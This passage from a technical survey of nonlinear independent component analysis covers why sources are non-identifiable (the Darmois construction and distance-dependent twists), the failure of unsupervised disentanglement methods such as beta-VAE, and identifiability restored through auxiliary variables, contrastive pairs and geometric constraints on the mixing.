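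The white square from the first section shows what goes wrong. Its position and half-side are independent and uniform, and suppose we observe its left and right edges. Take a square with centre 0.1 and half-side 0.2, so that its edges are at −0.1 and 0.3. Among all squares, the left edge has the cumulative value 0.875. Among squares whose left edge is at −0.1, the right edge is uniform between 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 has the value 0.5. We could also start with the right edge, or use the true sources. All three descriptions of this square are on a scale from 0 to 1:

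| Description | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Left edge, then right edge given the left | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Right edge, then left edge given the right | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Across all squares, each description has two independent uniform variables. Independence was the reason to prefer position and size to the two edges. Once nonlinear maps are allowed, the left edge is just as good an independent component if the other coordinate measures the right edge relative to it. But the left edge moves both when the square shifts and when it grows, so it mixes the two sources.

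An analyst can get another answer by exchanging the variables or by transforming the data before applying the construction. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, with the second method practically any smooth function of the observations can serve as the first component. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), call it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component on the basis of independence alone.

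Non-Gaussianity makes the sources recoverable when the mixing is linear, but not when it is nonlinear. Applying a further function to each coordinate can turn the uniform distributions into any others, including those of the true sources, so even an analyst who knew the true distributions in advance could not reject the false solution. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent coordinates even if the true sources were dependent. Finding independent coordinates is therefore no evidence that independent sources produced the data.

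### A rotation that depends on distance

The other way to build false solutions starts from the true sources and rearranges them without changing their distribution. A map that does this is called measure-preserving. If $m$ is such a map, then

$$x = f(s) = (f \circ m^{-1})\big(m(s)\big).$$

The sources $m(s)$ have the same distribution as $s$, and the mixing function $f \circ m^{-1}$ turns them into the same data, so no sample can distinguish the two models.

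An ordinary rotation preserves the joint distribution of two independent standard Gaussian sources, which is why linear ICA excludes this case. Nonlinear maps can preserve that distribution in many more ways. For example, we can rotate each point about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. The point $(1, 0)$ turns by 1 radian and lands at about $(0.54, 0.84)$, while $(2, 0)$ turns by 2 radians and lands at about $(-0.83, 1.82)$. The horizontal axis, along which only the first source varies, becomes a spiral along which both new coordinates vary.

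The cloud of points nevertheless looks the same as before. The Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin, which the map doesn't change. The map also preserves area, because it rotates each thin ring rigidly and neighbouring rings only slide past each other. In polar coordinates, it sends $(\rho, \varphi)$ to $(\rho, \varphi + \rho)$, which leaves the area element $\rho\, d\rho\, d\varphi$ unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore independent standard Gaussians, like the old ones.

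The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the old and new coordinates is 0.76, which would look like partial success in a test. If each point were instead rotated by ten times its distance, the MCC would be almost zero, but the new coordinates would still fit the data perfectly. The rotation angle can be nearly any function of the distance, so the ambiguity is an unknown function rather than a single unknown rotation.

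The same construction works for non-Gaussian sources. We first replace each source with its cumulative distribution value, and then with the standard Gaussian value at that quantile. The sources are now independent standard Gaussians, so we can twist them as before and then reverse the two replacements. For sources that are uniform between 0 and 1, the point $(0.84, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 0)$ on the Gaussian scale. The twist takes it to $(0.54, 0.84)$, and reversing the replacements gives about $(0.71, 0.80)$. The new coordinates are again independent and uniform. Excess kurtosis can identify uniform sources in the linear case, but here it is exactly $-1.2$ for both the true and the mixed coordinates, so it cannot distinguish them.

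A false solution can also match the true sources everywhere except in a small region. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a version of the twist for sources spread uniformly over a square, and credit the construction to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. It rotates only the points inside a chosen disc, by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. Knowing the correct source values for every point outside the disc would therefore not determine the values inside it.

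These results led researchers to look for further assumptions. In *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures* (2003), Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues concluded that nonlinear source separation is ill-posed, and that a method's outputs can be interpreted as sources only if the method uses some form of regularization, meaning a built-in preference among solutions.

### The hopes placed in beta-VAE

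In the 2010s, deep learning researchers took up the same problem under the name of disentanglement. They hoped that networks trained on unlabelled images would discover separate factors such as an object's position and shape. They expected such representations to make later tasks learnable from fewer examples and to let people intervene on one factor at a time.

Most of the methods modified the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder converts each image $x$ into a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate, and draws a random code $z$ from the resulting Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the image from the code. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed the beta-VAE, which maximizes

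$$E\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the code's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, and the beta-VAE uses a larger value.

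The reason for hope becomes clearer when the average penalty is split in two:

$$E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big] = I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. A large $\beta$ limits how much information the code carries about the image, and it also pushes the coordinates of the code towards independence. Researchers expected a network under this pressure to give each factor its own coordinate.

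Several variants followed. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the limit on information in the representation so the encoder can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE penalize dependence between the coordinates instead of restricting the information. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the representation towards the identity, which is the whitening condition of linear ICA.

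These penalties all apply to the distribution of the codes, but the counterexamples had already shown that a thoroughly mixed code can have the ideal distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that a Gaussian prior makes the problem worse because it also brings back the ordinary rotation ambiguity.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, put this objection to the disentanglement field directly. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Their theorem covers any latent vector $z$ with at least two coordinates and a density of the form $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For every such vector, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ from the latent space to itself with two properties:

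- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.
- Every partial derivative $\partial f_i / \partial z_j$ is nonzero almost everywhere.

The second property means that changing any one of the original coordinates changes all of the new ones. Locatello and colleagues call the two sets of coordinates completely entangled.

The proof uses the detour through the Gaussian scale, but with a fixed orthogonal matrix in place of the twist. The only requirement is that the matrix has no zero entries, so that every coordinate enters into every other. In two dimensions, one of the matrices from their recipe is

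$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a method learns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. The same images could equally have come from $f(z)$ through a different decoder, and the representation is completely entangled with respect to $f(z)$. The method's only input is the images, so its representation cannot be disentangled in both cases.

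Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that readers familiar with ICA might not find this result surprising, and cited Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Their new contribution was to explicitly construct coordinates that are entangled in every entry. Their proof covers only priors with independent coordinates, though they expected a similar result for others. Gresele and colleagues later observed that the Darmois construction already implies that, if data points are independent draws from one distribution, no fixed prior over the latent variables is enough for uniqueness, whether or not its coordinates are independent.

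### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem concerns what is possible in principle, and training might still have found the right factors in practice. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six methods: beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each on seven data sets, with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All the methods used the same network architecture, optimizer and ten-coordinate code, so that these choices would not cause differences in the results.

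The images were synthetic or carefully controlled, so the true factors were known. The dSprites data set contains simple two-dimensional shapes, and three others were variations on it with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. Six published scores measured disentanglement. One of them, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about each true factor and measures the difference between the amounts they carry. A large gap means that mainly one coordinate represents the factor.

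On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often outscored a run with a good setting.

Some runs scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to pick them out without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing a setting on one data set, where labels were available, and using it on another. With the same data set and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score changed too.

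Stronger penalties generally made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean, without the random noise, as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean unexpectedly became more correlated. Both can happen at once because adding independent noise to each coordinate weakens the correlations between them. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, since it penalizes correlations in the mean directly.

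Finally, the team tested whether disentangled representations make learning more efficient. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have better ratios. Locatello and colleagues advised caution about this result because their models had mostly failed to disentangle the factors. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, and the main conclusions did not change.

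The experiment is strong evidence about these six methods as people used them at the time, but weaker evidence that non-uniqueness caused the failures. Different seeds could reach different solutions because many solutions fit equally well, or because training sometimes stops at a poor one. The shared architecture made the comparison fair, but the results provide little evidence about other architectures.

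### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible data-generating process. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledged, it doesn't show that unsupervised disentanglement fails on real data. Real processes may have structure that a method can exploit through inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others). They argued that success requires suitable biases in both the method and the data. The method must prefer a particular set of solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. A strong preference in the method alone would give at most statistical identifiability.

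The beta-VAE already has a bias of this kind. If its encoder could produce any distribution of codes, twisting all the codes would leave the objective unchanged, because the decoder could undo the twist and neither part of the penalty would change. In practice, the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. A twist generally makes the noise in different coordinates correlated, which the encoder cannot reproduce. The objective can therefore favour one solution over another that fits the images equally well. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which VAE training encouraged different latent coordinates to change the image in perpendicular directions, and describe this as a good bias for disentanglement in practice. Whether it leads to the true factors still depends on how those factors affect the images.

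The counterexamples also look contrived. Gresele and colleagues point out that the Darmois construction always gives a triangular derivative matrix, and that the transformation through Gaussian variables must be tailored to the sources' distributions. Restricting the mixing function might exclude such solutions and keep the true one. For example, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proved in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that recovery is possible if the mixing preserves small distances and the sources are sufficiently non-Gaussian.

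Another way to rule out false solutions is to record a time stamp or label with each image. If the distribution of the sources changes with the time or label, a false solution must match the data at every time or for every label. For example, a twist that preserves one Gaussian distribution will usually distort another with different variances.

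## Extra observations that restore uniqueness, 2016 to 2021

The sources in a recording can change over time, as when a speaker is quiet in the first minute and loud in the second. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such changes can make the sources recoverable even when the mixing may be any smooth invertible function.

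The distance-dependent twist from the previous section shows why. Suppose both sources are standard Gaussians in the first minute, and the standard deviation of one doubles in the second minute. The twist leaves the round distribution of the first minute unchanged, but it bends the stretched distribution of the second minute into a spiral. The twisted coordinates are then dependent in the second minute, which rules out this false solution.

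### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka's method, time-contrastive learning, uses an ordinary classification task:

1. Cut the recording into segments of equal length and number them.
2. Train a neural network to tell from a single sample $x$ which segment it came from. The last hidden layer computes $n$ features $h(x)$, as many as there are sources. The score for segment $\tau$ is a linear function of them, $w_\tau^\top h(x) + b_\tau$.
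3. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the features.

To see why this works, suppose that in segment $\tau$ each source has a log density of the form $\lambda_i(\tau)\,q(s_i)$ plus a constant. The function $q$ stays the same throughout, and only the number $\lambda_i(\tau)$ changes. For a Gaussian source with mean 0, $q(s) = -s^2/2$ and $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is 1 divided by the variance. By the change-of-variables formula, the data in segment $\tau$ have the log density

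$$\log p_\tau(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\,q(s_i) - \log\lvert\det J\rvert + \text{constant}.$$

The determinant depends on the unknown mixing function and differs from point to point. But the mixing is the same in every segment, so subtracting the equation for segment 1 removes it:

$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_1(x) = \sum_i \big[\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)\big]\,q(s_i) + \text{constant}.$$

With unlimited data, the best classifier's score for segment $\tau$, measured relative to segment 1, equals the same difference of log densities. Collecting the equations for all segments gives

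$$L\,q(s) = W h(x) + \beta,$$

where row $\tau$ of $L$ contains the differences $\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)$. If the $n$ columns of $L$ are linearly independent, we can solve for $q(s) = A\,h(x) + d$, with $A$ invertible. The features are therefore a linear mixture of the functions $q(s_i)$, which linear ICA can separate.

For Gaussian sources, the features are mixtures of the squares $s_i^2$. Squares of Gaussians are not Gaussian, so Comon's theorem applies to them. Hyvärinen and Morioka also proved that the signs can be recovered, because the points where $s_i = 0$ divide the data space into two halves, with the source positive in one and negative in the other. They warn that recovering the signs may be very hard to implement. The final ICA step also needs the squares to be independent over the whole recording. If two speakers always become louder together, their squares are correlated,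 even if the voices are independent within each segment.

In a simulation, the method was given nonlinear mixtures of 20 sources whose scale changed between segments of 512 samples. It recovered the sources' absolute values reasonably well, while a linear ICA method, an older nonlinear one and an autoencoder all failed. More segments improved the results, and deeper mixing networks made them worse. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the method on brain recordings from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier later used the learned features to tell whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting, and it was more accurate with these features than with those from the other methods. Since the true sources of the recordings are unknown, this test can show that the features are useful but not that the method recovered the sources.

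### How two sources can fail to separate

Take two Gaussian sources with mean 0, and suppose that both have variance 1 in the first segment, 4 in the second and 9 in the third. Leaving out the first row of $L$, which is always zero, we get

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -3/4 & -3/4 \\ -8/9 & -8/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are equal, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. In every segment, the density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the twist fits all three segments perfectly. The classifier can recover only $s_1^2 + s_2^2$. More segments with equal variances would not help. The same failure occurs if one variance is always twice the other, because rescaling a source makes the variances equal.

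Now let the variances be $(1,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$. The matrix becomes

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -3/4 & 0 \\ 0 & -3/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, so both sources are recoverable. Two sources need at least three segments here, because the first serves only as a reference.

A source whose distribution never changes gives a column of zeros. Hyvärinen and Morioka use this case to extract only the sources that change, by learning fewer features than there are sources. Two or more unchanging sources remain ambiguous, because a transformation that mixes only them fits every segment.

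### Other auxiliary variables

The segment number is one example of an auxiliary variable, an extra observation $u$ that comes with each data point. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner gave the general form, in which the sources are independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u).$$

The variable $u$ could be the time, the previous sample, the soundtrack of a video or a class label. To recover the sources, the method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs with $u$ shuffled. The classifier's score must have the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i(x), u)$, so each feature $h_i(x)$ interacts with $u$ separately.

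The auxiliary variable $u$ must add information to the data. Suppose $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and we choose $u = x_1$. Then $s_1 = u - s_2$, so the sources are completely dependent given $u$. In general, no function of $x$ can serve as $u$, because that would allow recovery from $x$ alone, which the Darmois construction rules out.

Their main theorem requires $u$ to affect the sources in sufficiently varied ways. Let $v_i(y)$ be the true source $i$ written as a function of the recovered coordinates $y$. Both descriptions have independent coordinates given $u$ and fit the same data. Differentiating with respect to two different recovered coordinates, $y_j$ and $y_k$, then gives

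$$\sum_i \Big[\, q_i''(v_i,u)\;\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i \;+\; q_i'(v_i,u)\;\partial_j\partial_k v_i \Big] = c_{jk}(y),$$

where primes denote derivatives with respect to the source. The right-hand side does not depend on $u$, so subtracting the equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes it. This leaves a linear equation in $2n$ unknowns, namely the $n$ products $\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i$ and the $n$ second derivatives $\partial_j\partial_k v_i$. If $2n$ further values of $u$ give linearly independent equations, all the unknowns are zero. Each source then depends on only one recovered coordinate. The linear proof compared Hessians at two points under one mixing matrix, while this one compares several values of $u$ at the same point.

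The theorem therefore needs $2n+1$ values of $u$, or five for two sources. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner acknowledge that this is their only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. The assumption can't hold for sources with only one changing number $\lambda_i$ each, as in the variance examples. They proved a separate theorem for these sources, but it again leaves a linear map undetermined.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

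Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, applied the same idea to the VAE. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with a learned one that changes with $u$:

$$p(s \mid u) \propto \prod_i Q_i(s_i)\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_{ij}(u)\,T_{ij}(s_i)\Big].$$

Each source now has $k$ parameters that change with $u$. A Gaussian source whose mean and variance both change has $k = 2$, with $T_{i1}(s) = s$ and $T_{i2}(s) = s^2$. The rank condition requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ for which the $nk \times nk$ matrix of differences in $\lambda$ is invertible. The data then determine the functions $T_{ij}(s_i)$ up to a linear map. Under further smoothness conditions, the only remaining ambiguity is usually the order of the sources and a separate function applied to each.

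One exception is Gaussian sources with equal, fixed variances and means that change with $u$. Rotating them gives Gaussians with different means that are still independent for every $u$, so the original axes cannot be recovered even though the rank condition can hold.

The iVAE allows noise and fewer sources than observations, although with noise it can recover only a probability distribution over the sources for each data point. Khemakhem and colleagues tested it on five sources in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. In another test, one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without separating the sources. The iVAE still recovered them because it has to model the whole data distribution. The published paper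 also extended the theorem to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

### Dependence in time and space

Dependence between neighbouring samples in a time series can also provide the extra information. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Morioka trained a network to distinguish real consecutive samples from randomly paired ones. The method can recover sources whose distributions never change, if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

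Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, generalized this approach in a framework called SNICA. It covers dependence in space as well as time and needs no observed $u$, so an analyst doesn't have to know when a source switched states. The sources must be independent of each other, and each must depend on its own values at other times or places. The framework also allows noise with an unknown distribution. A separate theorem shows that, under conditions on the signal, the dependence between samples is enough to distinguish signal from noise.

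### Checking the condition

The main objection to these theorems is that the rank condition describes the distributions of the true sources, which the analyst does not observe. The simulations don't resolve this. Khemakhem and colleagues, for example, drew the values of $\lambda$ randomly and independently so that the condition would hold.

They argue that the matrix is singular only if all the differences in $\lambda$ lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, which has probability zero if the values vary randomly and independently. The matrix can be invertible even when the sources' variances increase together. For example, if one variance is $u$ and the other is $u^2$, then setting $u$ to 1, 2 and 3 gives variances of $(1,1)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,9)$, and the matrix is invertible.

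But real sources may not vary independently. If a volunteer's alertness strengthened every brain signal by the same factor, it would produce the failure described above. Variances that barely satisfy the condition, such as $(1,1)$, $(4,4.1)$ and $(9,9)$, are also a problem because solving the equations greatly amplifies estimation errors, as with two microphones placed close together.

The objection is too strong, because a failure of rank can be detected in the observed data. When the two variances are always equal, the log density ratios between segments are all multiples of one function, apart from constants, so a classifier with one feature would do as well as one with two. The proof by Khemakhem and colleagues also implies that if the true matrix is invertible, so is the matrix of any iVAE that fits the data perfectly. The converse also holds if the true sources belong to the assumed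 family. A nearly singular matrix in a well-fitted model is therefore a useful warning that the true matrix may not be invertible.

The assumption that the true sources are independent given $u$ is harder to check. Two people in conversation take turns, so within a ten-second segment one tends to be quiet while the other is loud. A model with independent coordinates might still fit some such data and give the same result in every training run. That would establish statistical identifiability, but the coordinates might not correspond to the two voices.

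### Learning from pairs

The extra observation can also be a second view of the same sources. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies views that are each produced by a different nonlinear function. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs that share one mixing function, as in contrastive learning. This is a common way to train image encoders without labels. The encoder learns to give similar representations to two related images, called a positive pair, and dissimilar ones to unrelated images. A positive pair is usually two altered copies of one photograph, for example with different crops or colours.

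The standard training loss is called InfoNCE. For a positive pair $(x, \tilde x)$ and unrelated images $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$, it is the average of

$$-\log \frac{e^{h(x)^\top h(\tilde x)/c}}{e^{h(x)^\top h(\tilde x)/c} + \sum_{m} e^{h(x)^\top h(x_m^-)/c}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that the latent vectors are uniform on a hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. Given $s$, its partner $\tilde s$ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa s^\top \tilde s}$. This is a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere centred on $s$, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps the partners closer together.

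The proof has three steps. As the number of unrelated images grows, minimizing the loss becomes equivalent to matching the distribution of partners implied by the encoder to the true one. The implied distribution is proportional to $e^{h(x)^\top h(\tilde x)/c}$. When the two match, $h(x)^\top h(\tilde x)$ is a constant multiple of $s^\top \tilde s$, so the encoder preserves the angle between any two latent vectors. Finally, a map of the sphere that preserves all angles is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

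For example, the latent vector might be the direction of a clock hand, with pairs of photographs taken at nearby times. The encoder recovers the angle between the hands in any two photographs, but not which direction is twelve o'clock or which way is clockwise. No method could do better under these assumptions, because rotating every latent vector leaves both distributions unchanged. The coordinates are not independent, since their squares must add up to 1, so uniqueness here comes from the assumed distribution of pairs.

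The axes are recoverable if the distribution of a latent vector's partner depends on them. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this for latent vectors in a box, for example when the partner's probability depends on the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates. Unlike Euclidean distance, this sum changes when the axes rotate.

They first tested the theory on ten latent variables mixed by a random network. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true latents that a linear function of the representation explains. With all assumptions satisfied, $R^2$ was 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for a network trained on the true latents and 67% for the unprocessed data. Changing the shape of the distributions had little effect, but $R^2$ dropped sharply when the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the partners of a single point, because positive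 pairs could then no longer be distinguished from unrelated ones.

They also rendered 250,000 images of a coloured object under a spotlight, using ten latents that included position, rotation and colour. The latents were distributed uniformly in a box. The table gives four of the results on held-out images.

| Encoder output | Positive pairs | $R^2$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Nearby latents | 0.97 | 0.98 |
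| Unrestricted | Nearby latents | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Sphere | Nearby latents | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Sphere | Altered copies of an image | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without the box, the encoder still recovered the latent space almost perfectly, but not its axes. In the last two rows, which are closer to ordinary practice, forcing the output onto a sphere lowered $R^2$ by about 0.3, and using altered copies lowered it by another 0.2.

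### When some latents vary more than others

Altering an image changes some latents much more than others. A colour shift, for example, changes an object's hue but not its shape. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations, the mismatched distributions had different shapes, but all latents still varied equally between partners. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) examined the unequal case in *InfoNCE*. They used ten latents, five with low variability and five with high. Training with the standard loss recovered almost nothing of the more variable five, with $R^2$ near 0.

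The modified loss, AnInfoNCE, measures similarity by a squared distance with a learned weight for each coordinate. It recovered both groups. In theory, the only remaining ambiguity is a rotation within each group of equally variable latents, so with the right loss, unequal variation helps to fix the axes. On generated images of handwritten digits, with ten different levels of variability, AnInfoNCE reached an $R^2$ of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for the standard loss.

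Rusak and colleagues could not measure the true latents of real photographs, so they tested whether a linear classifier could detect the alterations made to each image, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the new loss raised average accuracy on this test from 57.7% to 80.5% but lowered object recognition accuracy from 90.9% to 88.4%. On the larger ImageNet collection, object recognition accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

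Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to how the pairs are made. When they created pairs of rendered images by changing the true latents directly, both losses gave perfect object recognition, and the new loss raised $R^2$ (measured with a nonlinear fit) from 0.24 to 0.94. When they used altered copies of the same kind of images instead, the new loss reduced recognition accuracy from 100% to 84%. They also traced altered digit images back to a latent space and found that the changes did not follow the assumed bell-shaped distribution, and some had two peaks.

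## Geometric restrictions on the mixing, 2008 to 2025

False solutions often distort space. The distance-dependent twist preserves every area, but at distance 2 from the centre it stretches small steps in one direction by a factor of 2.4 and shrinks perpendicular steps to 0.41 of their length. A rule against such uneven stretching would exclude the twist without time stamps, labels or pairs. The rule must allow realistic mixing functions, and applying it requires a way to measure lengths and angles in the data.

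Most of the rules concern the matrix $J^\top J$. Column $i$ of the derivative matrix $J$ is $\partial f/\partial s_i$, the change in the data per unit change in source $i$. The diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are the squared lengths of these columns, and an off-diagonal entry is zero when the two corresponding columns are perpendicular. The matrix therefore determines how far the data move for any small change in the sources.

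### A metric from local noise

Singer and Coifman (2008), in *Non-linear independent component analysis with diffusion maps*, took their measure of length from random fluctuations. They assumed that each source drifts and jitters over time independently of the others, and they rescaled the sources so that the jitter is equally strong in all of them. If the system starts many times from the same state, the source values after a short time $\Delta t$ form a round cloud. The mixing function turns this cloud into an ellipse, whose covariance is approximately

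$$C = \Delta t\, J J^\top .$$

The covariance determines $J$ only up to a rotation, as in whitening, but distances between sources don't depend on that rotation. For two nearby data points $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert s - s'\rVert^2 \approx \tfrac12 (x-x')^\top\big[(JJ^\top)^{-1}(x) + (JJ^\top)^{-1}(x')\big](x-x').$$

The method proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance around each data point from short repeated runs.
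2. Use the formula to estimate the distance between the sources of each pair of points.
3. Define a random walk that jumps between data points, mostly to points whose sources are close.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of the walk's transition matrix. These are patterns over the data points that fade as the walk proceeds, each at its own rate.

With enough data, the walk behaves like a diffusion in the space of the sources, even though the computer has only the mixed data. If the sources are independent, the diffusion splits into a separate one for each source, so some patterns depend on only one source.

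Singer and Coifman tested this on two sources spread uniformly over a unit square, with $x_1 = s_1 + s_2^3$ and $x_2 = s_2 - s_1^3$. The patterns that faded most slowly were $\cos(\pi s_1)$ and $\cos(\pi s_2)$, each of which determines its source. They faded at the same rate, so the computation returned linear combinations of them, and separating them required a further pattern. Random walks based on ordinary distances between the data points gave nonlinear mixtures of the sources.

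This approach allows nearly any smooth invertible mixing, but it requires data about the dynamics. The test used 200 short runs from each of 2,000 states. A simulator can supply these, but a collection of unrelated photographs can't. David Levin, also in 2008, used the local covariance of a signal's velocity as a metric and looked for coordinates in which it is diagonal everywhere. ("Riemannian" ICA can also mean an algorithm that searches over the curved space of rotation matrices, which is a different matter.)

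### Local isometries

Without repeated runs, the simplest choice is to trust the distances between the data points themselves. A mixing function is a local isometry if $J^\top J = I$, so that a small step in the sources causes a step of the same length in the data. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an example. The map

$$f(s_1, s_2) = (\cos s_1,\ \sin s_1,\ s_2)$$

bends a flat strip into part of a cylinder without stretching it.

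The example depends on having more observed variables (three) than sources (two). Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a local isometry between spaces of equal dimension is always affine, specifically a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. Similarly, a flat sheet confined to a plane can turn and slide but can't bend. With as many observations as sources, the assumption therefore reduces the problem to linear ICA. It adds something new when the data have more dimensions than the sources, as images do.

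The same fact also gives uniqueness. Suppose two local isometries, $f$ and $\tilde f$, produce the same data surface. Mapping one set of sources to the surface with $f$, and then to the other set with $\tilde f^{-1}$, is an isometry between flat spaces of equal dimension. This map must be affine, so only a rotation or reflection and a shift remain unknown. Linear ICA then finds the axes if the sources are non-Gaussian.

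Horan and colleagues turned this argument into a method by joining two existing algorithms. The first is Hessian eigenmaps, which Donoho and Grimes published in 2003, and the second is FastICA:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of each data point.
2. Apply PCA to each neighbourhood, which gives local flat coordinates.
3. Use these coordinates to build a matrix that measures how strongly any function on the data surface curves, through its second derivatives.
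4. Find the functions that curve least. On a flattened surface, the only functions with no curvature are constants and linear functions of the sources, so $n$ sources give $n+1$ of them.
5. Discard the constant and run FastICA on the rest.

With unlimited data, this procedure recovers the sources up to their order and a separate function applied to each. The isometry condition only has to hold after some rescaling of each source followed by a linear mixture, so the true sources need not satisfy it themselves.

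Horan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of simple images and eight sets of realistic ones, each with 3,000 images. They made the realistic images with StyleGAN2, an image-generating network, by varying two of its internal directions, such as those controlling a cat's pose and fur colour. The method recovered both factors in all eight realistic sets, while the ordinary autoencoders they tried did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the method's MCC was 0.97, against 0.39 for one autoencoder. The method took about seven seconds per set, while training an autoencoder took over an hour.

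The researchers chose the method's only setting, the number of neighbours, without using labels. They computed the correlation between short distances in the images and the corresponding distances in the recovered coordinates, and kept the number that gave the highest correlation. On the same set of cats, this correlation was 0.68 for the new method and 0.12 for the autoencoder, so an analyst can partly check the isometry assumption from the data.

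The tests were favourable in other ways. Three thousand images cover a two-dimensional surface very densely, but matching that density in ten dimensions would require an impractical number of images. Horan and colleagues warn that sampling noise can make such methods give wrong results when data are sparse. The factors were also principal components of the generator's internal space, and so perpendicular there, which may have made the images better suited to a geometric method than ordinary photographs.

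The white square shows how the assumption can fail. Blur the images slightly, so that the pixels change smoothly as an edge moves. The squared size of the change is then proportional to the edge's length times the squared distance it moves. Shifting the centre by $dp$ moves the two vertical edges, each of length $2r$, and enlarging the half-side by $dr$ moves all four edges. Up to a constant, a small step therefore has squared length

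$$4r\,dp^2 + 8r\,dr^2 .$$

There is no $dp\,dr$ term because the contributions of the left and right edges cancel. The factor $r$ prevents the mixing from being a local isometry, and rescaling position and size separately cannot remove it. If the square instead keeps its size and moves horizontally and vertically, the factor is constant and the assumption holds. Horan and colleagues used such images for one of their two simple tests.

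### Conformal maps and Liouville's theorem

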